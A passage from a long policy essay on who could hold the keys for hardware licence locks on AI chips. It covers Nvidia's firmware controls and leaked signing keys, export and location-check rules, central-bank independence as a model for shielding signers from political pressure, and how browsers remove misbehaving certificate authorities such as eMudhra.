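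In February 2021 Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which its new RTX 3060 could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more of the cards would reach gamers. The chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another to enforce the limit. A month later Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed it completely.

A maker could turn the same control into a licence scheme in four steps:

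1. It writes firmware that counts the chip's work and slows the chip to a crawl unless it has a valid licence.
2. It signs the firmware, so that its chips will load it.
3. It has the update burn a tiny fuse in the chip, after which the chip rejects older versions.
4. It makes new drivers and software work only with the new firmware, so that owners have a reason to install it.

Once an update installs the licence check on existing chips, whoever holds the licence key decides whether those chips run. An owner who never updates would avoid the check, so the method works better on new chips that leave the factory with it installed.

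Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, and that designers could add a maximum set by a licence. This would be the cheapest option, but Ansari also rates it the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers built the counters for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can reach them. Ansari suggests using the counters at first for domestic rules and cooperative cloud companies, and developing a separate sealed processor for anything that needs more assurance.

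### An outside signer has to trust the factory

Manufacturers have installed the wrong keys. In 2024 the security firm Binarly found that hundreds of computer models from well-known brands contained a test key that its supplier had labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of the key had leaked, so an attacker with access to one of these computers could sign start-up software that the computer would accept.

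That was carelessness, but a maker could also cheat a signer deliberately by installing a second public key alongside the right one. Inspectors could confirm that a chip accepts the signer's licences and rejects some forgeries, but no number of such tests would prove that it accepts no other key. They would need to read the design and then check under a microscope that the finished chip matches it.

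Inspectors can't do that to every chip, but they can sample. Suppose a maker left the lock out of 1% of its chips, all meant for one favoured customer. A random sample of 300 would include at least one chip without the lock about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But this works only if the inspectors' pool includes the favoured customer's chips, and a maker helping its own government would try to keep them out.

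Even a correctly installed key is not enough if firmware performs the check. The maker could publish an update that ignores licences, or one that requires a licence issued by the maker, and three signers on three continents could not prevent it. Whoever holds the key that signs firmware could in effect override all the authorization keys.

Petrie's security blocks avoid this by checking licences in fixed circuits. A firmware-based scheme could instead require both the maker and the signers to approve every update. As with other rule changes, updates would need a high approval threshold, because otherwise the maker and two signers could issue firmware that removed the third. But if all three signers had to approve, any one of them could delay an urgent security fix.

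### The stolen certificates of 2022

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and, by its own account, took about a terabyte of data. One of its demands was that Nvidia remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. The group then published some of the data, including two Windows driver-signing certificates and their private keys.

Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for old certificates to keep old hardware working. Within days, criminals were using the certificates to sign malicious programs in Nvidia's name.

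These keys did not sign chip firmware, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ got the ones that do. But Nvidia had left retired private keys where an intruder could copy them. IANA, by contrast, destroys its root keys after retiring them. Keeping a retired authorization key would be more dangerous, because chips that trust it may stay in use for years after the signer switches to a new key.

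A worse loss followed in 2023, when extortionists published data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. The data included private keys for checking start-up software on more than a hundred models. MSI could not replace the matching fingerprints because it had burned them into the hardware.

Chipmakers know better than anyone how to build chips that check signatures at enormous scale. But their record of guarding the private keys is less impressive than IANA's, and far less of it is public.

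### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required chipmakers to add tracking technology. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that the bill also left open the possibility of remote kill switches. That summer, the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. China's internet regulator then summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. Nvidia denied that it did.

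The following week, in August, Nvidia's chief security officer answered both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that such controls would help hackers and create a single point of failure. He compared a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale.

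His historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the American government promoted in 1993. NIST and part of the Treasury each kept half of what the government needed to unlock a chip's messages, and both answered to the president. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the system by trying values until one passed a 16-bit check, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

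The Clipper chip is a good warning against having two keyholders under one government and against locks that no outsider has tested. The argument about hackers applies less well to authorization keys. Chips halt when a signature is missing, so a thief who stole a key could keep them running during a pause but couldn't switch them off. The objection about a single point of failure is fair, because a signer that lost its only key would halt every chip that depended on it.

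Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, whatever the engineering merits, because a Chinese customer who believed that Washington could switch off an H20 would have bought a Huawei chip instead.

### Location checks since November 2026

Nvidia's post defended software that customers could choose to use. Fifteen months later, Nvidia made a location check compulsory for foreign cloud companies. The check relies on one such program, Fleet Intelligence, which reports the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), but has not said how many it has sold in total.

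The program estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back through optical fibre, so a reply that fast means the chip is no more than 20 miles away. An owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light.

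Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that this kind of location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it could confuse Singapore with the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. It also doesn't show who is using a chip over the internet. Voltgrid News adds that the signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and that a well-resourced opponent could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

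Nvidia has not said what will happen to providers that refuse to use Fleet Intelligence. The program would give a per-chip signer much of the evidence for refusing a licence.

Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course build the tracking the act required. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If his account is right, Nvidia has not always been candid about what it can do, and a signer should be wary of a chipmaker's estimate of how long a chip lock will take to build.

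### How far Washington controls an American chipmaker

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on AI chips in foreign data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule adds restrictions for more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sellers have 90 days to get licences for sales already under way. The department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice and public comment.

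These are export licences rather than authorization keys, but they show how far customers in Brazil or Malaysia could rely on a key held by an American company. If the US government can change the terms for five countries in a day, it could tell a chipmaker to stop authorizing their chips just as quickly.

Governments can also loosen export controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. A government that takes a share of chip sales has its own financial reason to keep chips running.

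The Chip Security Act is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the other bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

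The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. This can be hardware, firmware, software or just a periodic audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit, so inspections need to come at random or at very short notice. The bill may affect an authorization scheme mainly by making chipmakers build secure identity and reporting into more chips. But they would build these features for one government, and other countries might distrust them.

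Nvidia is also one of six companies carrying out the White House Accord, a set of voluntary AI safety commitments that President Trump and technology executives agreed to on 29 September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal controls are due a month later. These commitments concern how AI models behave and would not require Nvidia to show an auditor how it guards its firmware keys, which a signer would want to know.

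Washington also exerts influence through personal contact. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips, and returned on 23 November, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화*. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export control list the same day. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Trump called Huang twice during his absence. Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about Huang's return.

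At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Beijing would probably ask the same question, but with an overseer other than the US government in mind.

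### Huawei and other Chinese makers

A Chinese chipmaker could also hold a key, in an attempt to restore the balance. Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and controls their firmware much as Nvidia controls its own. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so the US government would see a signature from Huawei as one from the Chinese government.

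Chinese rules on software flaws would make cooperation harder still. Since September 2021, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's supplier. If Huawei discovered a way around the lock on its chips, it would have to tell the Chinese government but might not be allowed to warn a signer in Geneva.

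American companies can receive secret orders too, but they have more room to resist. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write and sign iPhone software that would let the FBI guess a dead gunman's passcode. Apple fought the order publicly. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case in March, so no higher court decided whether the government can force a company to use its signing key. There is no well-known case of a Chinese company openly refusing a comparable demand. An American chipmaker is therefore somewhat more independent of its government than a Chinese one, but not enough to reassure China.

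A worldwide scheme can't simply leave out the Chinese makers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Some of China's share runs on Nvidia chips, but its new data centres increasingly use domestic ones. If all 15% lay outside the scheme, a pause could stop at most 85% of the total, less than the 90–99% Buterin wants.

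### Caliptra and other consortia

Chipmakers also work together on security. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for the small part of a chip that checks firmware and proves the chip's identity. Anyone can read the design and look for flaws, which addresses one of the complaints about Clipper. Ansari notes that researchers have recommended Caliptra as a basis for the sealed processor in flexHEG.

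Caliptra has two features that a chip lock could borrow. It can require signatures from both the chip's maker and its owner before it loads firmware, so engineers have already built a simple 2-of-2 rule. It also stores several of the maker's public keys and can permanently disable one by burning a fuse. A signer whose key was stolen could use a similar mechanism to move chips to a spare key.

| Consortium | Members | Who votes | What it operates |
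|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Alliance, host of Caliptra | Mostly chip and cloud companies | Paying members on the board, engineers on technical questions | Shared code, but no keys for members' chips |
| RISC-V International | Companies and universities worldwide, many of them Chinese | Top-tier members and elected representatives | Specifications for processors |
| Trusted Computing Group | Computer and chip companies | Top-tier members on the board | Specifications and certification for security chips |
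| AACS, for Blu-ray discs | Eight founders from technology and film | The founders | Keys for disc players |

The CHIPS Alliance is subject to American law because it belongs to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project, which the foundation also supports, removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. RISC-V International moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to try to avoid this sort of problem. It is more geographically balanced than Caliptra's founders, but it publishes documents and has never had to sign anything on a deadline.

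Of these four, only AACS runs a comparable service. It can give each disc player its own set of keys and later cancel them, after which that player can't play new discs. In 2007 hackers extracted keys from a popular software player. AACS cancelled the keys, and users had to install an update, but the hackers had a new key within weeks. AACS suggests that a consortium can run a licensing scheme for many years and withhold permission from products made by its own customers. But AACS's founders wanted to stop copying because it cost them money, and chipmakers have no similar reason to stop their customers' chips.

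### Selling chips and withholding signatures

A long pause would leave Nvidia's customers with idle chips and little reason to order more, so the company would very likely sign authorizations in a crisis. It has already resisted milder restrictions. Faisal reports that at the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against an earlier chip bill, and Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks attributed to him. As a signer, Nvidia would probably do no more than ICANN to bring about a pause.

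Market concentration makes this worse, because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips outside China. If it held the key, it would control authorization for much of the market and have power over cloud companies that design competing chips. It could delay licences for a customer considering a switch to another supplier. Sharing the key among several chipmakers would limit favouritism, but they would all lose sales in a pause.

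Chipmakers are better suited to building the lock, publishing its design and delivering licences that others have signed. That role would use nearly all their expertise without asking them to act against their own interests. But they would still hold the firmware keys. If they could use those keys to switch off the licence check, persuading them to share control of updates matters more than choosing the third signer.

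## Protecting a signer from political pressure: the central bank model

A pause would be expensive for governments as well as chipmakers, because governments also rely on AI for growth and tax revenue. They face a similar temptation in monetary policy, where they promise low inflation but can gain by letting it rise before an election. Many have therefore given control of interest rates to a central bank that they cannot easily overrule.

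### Promises that become costly to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977, using a flood plain as one example. A government wants nobody to build there, so it says it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the money. People foresee this, so they build anyway.

Inflation works in a similar way. When prices rise faster than people expected, output and employment go up for a while. Suppose a government wants to minimize

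loss = π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, k is how far the government wants output above its normal level, and λ is how much it cares about output. If it takes expectations as given, its best choice is π = λ(k + πᵉ − π). But people work this out and expect it, so πᵉ equals π and inflation settles at λk. With λ = 0.5 and k = 4, inflation is 2% and output is no higher than normal. The government would have done better with zero inflation, but nobody would have believed a promise of it.

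In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. With λ = 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4%. Rogoff also found that the banker should still care somewhat about output, because one who cared only about inflation would do too little to help the economy through something like an oil shock.

Governments could likewise agree, while AI still seemed safe, to halt the world's chips if it became dangerous. But when the time came, they would see data centres sit idle and share prices fall, in return for avoiding a disaster that might never have happened. The most dangerous models might also be the most profitable, so the pauses the world most needed could be the most expensive. Developers who expected governments to give in would keep their staff and chips ready, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect the government to protect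 them.

Some invented figures show why it matters who makes the weekly decision. If a government reconsiders a pause every week and has a 2% chance of giving in each time, the pause has a 35% chance of lasting a year (0.98⁵²) and a 12% chance of lasting two. If officials with better protection have a 0.1% chance of giving in each week, the chances of the pause lasting that long rise to 95% and 90%.

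Rogoff's argument is a reason to choose signers who are somewhat more cautious than the governments that appoint them. Under a 3-of-3 rule, though, the most cautious signer already decides when chips stop, so choosing all three for their caution could cause many unwanted stops.

### What a signer could copy from central bank law

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) begins with a children's story. Frog puts cookies in a box, ties it with string and puts it on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them. Toad keeps pointing out that they can still get at the cookies. Similarly, a government can repeal the law that protects its central bank, but that takes time and people notice.

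The study scores central bank laws from 0 to 1 on 16 items, which it combines into an index of independence.

| Part of the law | Weight | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor's job | 20% | Term over 8 years, no provision for dismissal | Term under 4 years, government can dismiss at will |
| Policy decisions | 15% | Bank decides and has the final word | Government decides |
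| Objectives | 15% | Price stability comes first | Price stability not among the objectives |
| Lending to the government | 50% | No lending, or very strict limits | No limits |

**Terms.** The heads of the IAEA and ITU serve four-year terms, which would score 0.25, and members of the UN's scientific panel serve three-year terms, which would score 0. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so a president who serves eight years would normally fill only four seats. A signer could have nine members who each serve a single nine-year term, with one replaced each year. Governments could then change only two members during a two-year pause. A refusal backed by seven members would survive both replacements, but one new member could reverse a five-to-four decision.

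The signer's founding treaty could list the grounds for removing a member, such as taking money from a chip owner or breaking the rules for handling the key. A panel of judges from several countries would hear the case, and the member would stay in office until the panel ruled. The head of the chemical weapons agency, by contrast, won his case only after his successor had taken over.

**Income.** The Federal Reserve sets its own budget without needing money from Congress. An endowment of about $180 million, earning 3% after inflation, could fund a weekly signer that cost $5.5 million a year. A fee on new chips would be easier to arrange, but a long pause would reduce chip sales and therefore the signer's income. The endowment should be spread over several countries, because a court order could freeze the money held in any one of them, as happened to AFRINIC's bank accounts.

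**Mandate.** A central bank that must also pursue full employment scores only 0.4 for its objectives. Cukierman and colleagues found that only West Germany and the Philippines gave their central banks an unequivocal mandate for price stability. A signer with an equally narrow mandate would sign unless specified dangers arose, and would have no duty to promote AI. Cochrane (2025), in *Central Bank Independence*, argues that independence requires accountability and limits on a bank's mandate and tools, and a weekly global signature is already a very limited tool.

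The EU treaties forbid the European Central Bank from taking instructions from governments, and forbid governments from trying to influence it. A signer would need both rules, and could publish a log of every contact with a government. Canada's finance minister can override the central bank, but only through a written, published order. No minister has done so since the rule took effect in 1967. A similar rule for a signer would let governments lawfully end a pause they thought was mistaken, but they would have to take the blame if they were wrong.

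The Federal Reserve publishes its members' votes on interest rates, and it releases the minutes three weeks after each meeting. A signer could publish its vote and main reasons immediately. It could let only a few scientists with security clearances see any evidence that would help someone build a weapon. In *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) argue that transparency is not enough and that central banks should face sanctions when they miss their objectives. It is hard to see how such sanctions could work for a signer whose objective is to prevent something rare.

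### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries. Inflation from 1955 to 1988 averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least. Independence made little difference to growth or unemployment, so it appeared to lower inflation without a downside. A pause would have a large and obvious downside, so it would be harder to persuade people to leave that decision to independent officials.

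Cukierman and colleagues studied central banks in up to 72 countries over four decades. Among the 21 industrial countries, those whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. This was not true among the 51 developing countries, where how often the bank's governor changed predicted inflation better. They explain that custom or power politics fills the gaps in laws, and that governments sometimes ignore even clear laws.

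It is less certain which protections matter most. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports that the link between independence and low inflation in industrial countries comes mainly from letting central banks refuse to finance deficits and giving price stability priority. It found that insulating the board from politics had a negligible effect. If the same is true of signers, making favours impossible, as a global signature does, may help more than giving board members long terms.

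These are correlations, and Posen objects in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that countries did not choose their central bank laws at random. In his account, a financial industry that dislikes inflation lobbies for an independent bank and also supports it when it raises interest rates. If so, copying the law without having such a lobby would achieve little. This is a serious problem for a signer, because the industry that understands AI chips best would lose money in a pause. Rogoff similarly argued in 2019 that the letter of the law "has little meaning if political support is lacking" (quoted in Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*).

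Later research is somewhat more encouraging. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Why central bank independence matters* (2025) describes a study of 155 central banks over 50 years, in which reforms that increased independence lowered inflation, most of all in democracies. Governments have also kept passing such reforms, with 35 increasing independence and only 7 reducing it after 2016, according to figures cited by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. But Eijffinger and de Haan found that the indices used in such studies give some banks strikingly different scores, so small differences between countries probably mean little.

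A government can also pass a reform that gives its central bank legal independence, then regain influence in practice by appointing a friendly governor. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* calls this a "seesaw effect". A signer's rules for choosing members therefore need as much care as its rules for dismissing them.

### How often governments press central banks

Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* draws on regular country reports by two business research firms. For every quarter since 2010, she recorded whether the reports mentioned political pressure on the central bank and whether the bank was resisting. Of 118 central banks, 39% came under pressure at least once. The share under pressure averaged about 6% per quarter and reached 14% in early 2019. She notes in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) that the true figures may be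 higher.

More than 90% of the pressure was for easier policy, meaning lower interest rates or more money. For a signer, the equivalent would be pressure to keep signing, which is another reason to worry more about a failed pause than an unwanted stop. Central banks with strong legal protection came under pressure about as often as others. Pressure was less common in democracies and in countries with more checks on the executive.

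In an average year, about 10% of the banks came under pressure, according to Binder (2021). If each of three signers independently faced the same risk, there would be a 47% chance that at least one came under pressure during a two-year pause (1 − 0.9⁶). The real chance would be close to 100%, because halting the world's AI chips is more disruptive than anything central banks do in most years. Reuters' *Inflation fight again putting central bank independence under strain* quotes an IMF official saying that independence is easy while inflation is low and much harder when a bank has to do things people dislike. A signer might likewise look independent through ten years of routine signatures and then give in the first time it had to refuse.

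### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he became the first president to try to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) sets out the events. On 20 August the head of the federal housing finance agency posted a letter accusing the governor, Lisa Cook, of claiming two homes as her main residence to get better loans in 2021, before she became a governor. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and sent her a dismissal letter five days later. Cook denies the accusation.

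She sued, and a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld that order by five votes to four. It held that courts can review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor, that the law sets a "substantial threshold" for cause, and that the governor must have a chance to answer the evidence before being dismissed. It did not fully define cause, and it said Trump could try again to dismiss her.

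The temporary order may have been the most useful protection, because it let Cook vote on interest rates during the 44 weeks between the letter of dismissal and the Supreme Court's ruling. A member of a signer's board who was dismissed without such an order would have missed 44 weekly decisions in that time.

On the same day, the court ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, even where Congress has required a reason (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The Federal Reserve is an exception because of the long American tradition of independent central banking. Congress therefore probably could not give the head of the American AI testing centre the same protection. Giving the key to the Federal Reserve might not work either, because the court declined to say that Congress could give the Fed regulatory powers with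 little connection to monetary policy.

The White House tried again on 9 October, when it set up a committee to investigate Cook, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). It later moved her hearing from 5 November to 14 December. EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that she will not attend unless the White House changes the panel and gives her time to study the evidence. Her lawyer particularly objects to Kevin Hassett, a Trump adviser, sitting on the panel.

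Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, was also a target. The Justice Department tried to investigate him over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas and the case ended before October, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*. Kohn (2026), in *Challenges to independence*, considers the threats to the Federal Reserve the most serious since 1951, when it won the freedom to set interest rates independently of the Treasury.

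Neither accusation was about interest rates. A signer's members should expect opponents to go through their mortgages, tax returns and travel expenses, so the signer should vet them thoroughly beforehand and pay their legal costs. Its treaty could also limit the grounds for dismissal to conduct in office. The district judge read American law that way, but the Supreme Court found that reading too strict.

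### Where a signer differs from a central bank

Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so people can see roughly how well a central bank is doing. But if a pause prevents a disaster, critics can say the danger was imaginary. A signer could publish in advance which test results would make it refuse, and let others repeat the tests. They could then confirm that it had followed its rules, but they would still have no proof that the rules were right.

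Central banks also get more practice than a signer would. They usually change interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point and can reverse a mistake a few weeks later. A signer might never refuse an authorization until a crisis, and its first refusal would halt all the chips at once.

Cook could ask American courts to enforce a federal law against the president. A global signer's members would have no court with power over all the governments pressuring them, even if they had legal immunity like the BIS's.

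The European Central Bank comes closest to a solution. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the national central bank, from his post over bribery allegations. He and the European Central Bank challenged the ban at the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled it a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023, so the EU court may well have protected someone who deserved to lose his job. Latvia obeyed the EU court because it had already accepted the court's authority over much of its law, which neither the United States nor China has done with any similar court.

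A signer would in one respect be harder to overrule than a central bank. A parliament can take back control of interest rates by passing a law, but it cannot change a public key fixed in millions of chips. Unless the chipmaker could bypass the lock with new firmware, governments that wanted their chips back would have to persuade the signer or replace the hardware. This makes a promise easier to keep, but it also makes a bad signer more dangerous than a bad central bank.

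### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. The table applies his main conditions to a signer.

| Condition | Global signature | Per-chip licences |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can state the goal clearly | Not yet, because nobody has defined "too dangerous" | Yes, for a rule such as "no smuggled chips" |
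| Society has stable preferences about a serious harm | Perhaps, for a catastrophe | Less so, because export rules change often |
| Governments cannot credibly bind themselves | Yes | Partly |
| The tool works, and outside experts can judge its use | Only if most chips have the lock | Only if owners cannot remove the lock |
| Officials make no big choices about values or who gains and loses | No, because a pause helps whoever is behind | No, if they choose which countries get chips |
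| A legislature can oversee them | No, because there is no world parliament | Yes, for a national scheme |

A global signer that decided for itself when AI had become too dangerous would therefore fail several of the conditions. The decision would affect the balance of power between the United States and China, and Tucker would leave choices of that size to elected politicians.

The case is much stronger for a signer that only keeps a pause going. Governments would start the pause and set its length, say a year, and the signer would then refuse to sign each week until the year was up. The goal would be clear, and politicians would already have decided who gains and loses. The signer would be needed for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave, that governments may not keep the promise once it hurts. If the danger turned out not to be real, governments could end the pause early with a public order,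 as in Canada, though this should need more votes than starting the pause did.

This would not help if governments never agreed to start a pause. Someone would still have to raise the alarm, as in the arrangement suggested for the Security Council.

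## Removing a signer that misbehaves: the record of certificate authorities

The laws and treaties that keep governments from overruling a signer would also protect a signer that misbehaves. If a signer loses its key, hides a break-in or sells favours, somebody must be able to take away its power to sign. Browser makers have been doing this for 15 years to certificate authorities, the organizations whose signatures browsers use to check that a website is genuine.

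### Who decides which signatures a browser accepts

When someone opens their bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file that contains the site's name and public key. A certificate authority signed the file after checking that the applicant controls that name. Most authorities are companies, and a few are government agencies. Each keeps a root key that it seldom uses. The authority uses the root key to certify intermediate keys, and uses those to sign websites' certificates.

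A browser accepts a certificate only if it leads back to a root key on a built-in list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, keep the most important lists. Any of them can stop accepting a certificate authority's signatures, a decision known as distrust.

Browsers trust several dozen certificate authorities, and any one of them can vouch for any website. This amounts to a 1-of-n signing rule, so a thief needs only the worst-guarded key. But browser makers can drop an authority without disrupting much of the web, because its customers can get new certificates from a competitor.

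### eMudhra, from discovery to replacement

The latest removal began on 17 October 2026, when a researcher calling himself Wayne reported that anyone could guess eight intermediate keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. Each private key is a number, d, and the public key is d × G, where G is a standard point on an elliptic curve. A safe d is a random number of more than 100 digits. All eight of eMudhra's numbers were below 256, and one was 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes recovering them on a laptop in less than a second by calculating 1 × G, 2 × G and so on until the results matched the public keys.

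Wayne proved he had the keys by signing a message with each of them, according to Markovic's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). His report arrived at 18:05 UTC, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* reports that by 19:45 Chrome had blocked the six keys that sign for websites, and by 22:59 Firefox had too. Neither block required users to update or restart anything. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

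Mozilla announced the problem on 20 October, and the discussion moved to a public ticket. Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard* says that anyone can open a ticket about an authority that breaks the rules, and that the authority is expected to answer with an incident report. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was voluntarily leaving the website certificate business. Its shares had fallen 40% in two days, according to Otto's *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (2026).

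Google still had to decide about a second eMudhra root key, which had no known flaw. In early November, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explained that eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about how it handled its keys. Chrome would therefore reject certificates issued under that root after 16 November but keep accepting older ones. A cutoff date like this is the usual way to remove an authority when no outsider is known to have its keys, because it gives customers time to switch to another authority.

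eMudhra's incident report, filed on 10 November, justified some of the suspicion. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) describes how 16 private keys from one key ceremony had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer, outside the hardware security module. Eight of them were not weak, but eMudhra revoked those too, because it could not show that it had followed its own rules.

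Customers had about 30,000 certificates to replace, and some had to replace theirs twice. Many American customers first moved to eMudhra's second root. InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities, then switched to another company and asked its members to replace the affected certificates by 16 November. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* links to complaints that Firefox could not open two Indian government websites.

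The browser makers acted quickly once they knew about the weak keys. The keys were in a public database where outsiders could find the flaw, but it took over 17 months for one of them to do so. Hanno (2026), in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, says someone suggested in November 2025 that his tool for finding weak keys should check for small numbers like these. He had already written a script that generated the key 4, and he regularly scanned the database that contained eMudhra's certificates, but he wanted a more elegant method and never ran the simple check.

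### Public logs of certificates

Outsiders can also look for false certificates, thanks to a system that Google engineers designed after a break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011. It works in four steps:

1. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt.
3. The browser rejects the certificate unless it comes with receipts from logs that the browser maker has approved.
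4. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their names that they didn't request.

The log's operator cannot quietly delete an entry. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single number summarizes the whole log. Changing or deleting any entry changes that number. About 30 of the intermediate results are enough to prove that a particular certificate is in a log of a billion.

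The receipts also stop an authority from evading a cutoff by backdating its certificates, as the Chinese authority WoSign did to avoid a ban on an outdated hash function. For eMudhra's second root, Chrome therefore uses the earliest log receipt and ignores the date on the certificate.

No website certificate signed with eMudhra's weak keys appeared in the logs, so Chrome would have rejected any forgery. But Helme points out that logs detect false certificates without preventing them, and that most software other than browsers never checks for a receipt. An attacker could have fooled such software without leaving a trace in the logs.

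### Why Symantec took 21 months

In this table, discovery means the first report to browser makers or the public, and distrust means the date from which a major browser rejected at least some of the authority's certificates.

| Authority | Problem | Discovery | Distrust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, Netherlands | Intruders made at least 531 false certificates | 28 August 2011 | 29 August 2011 | About 1 day |
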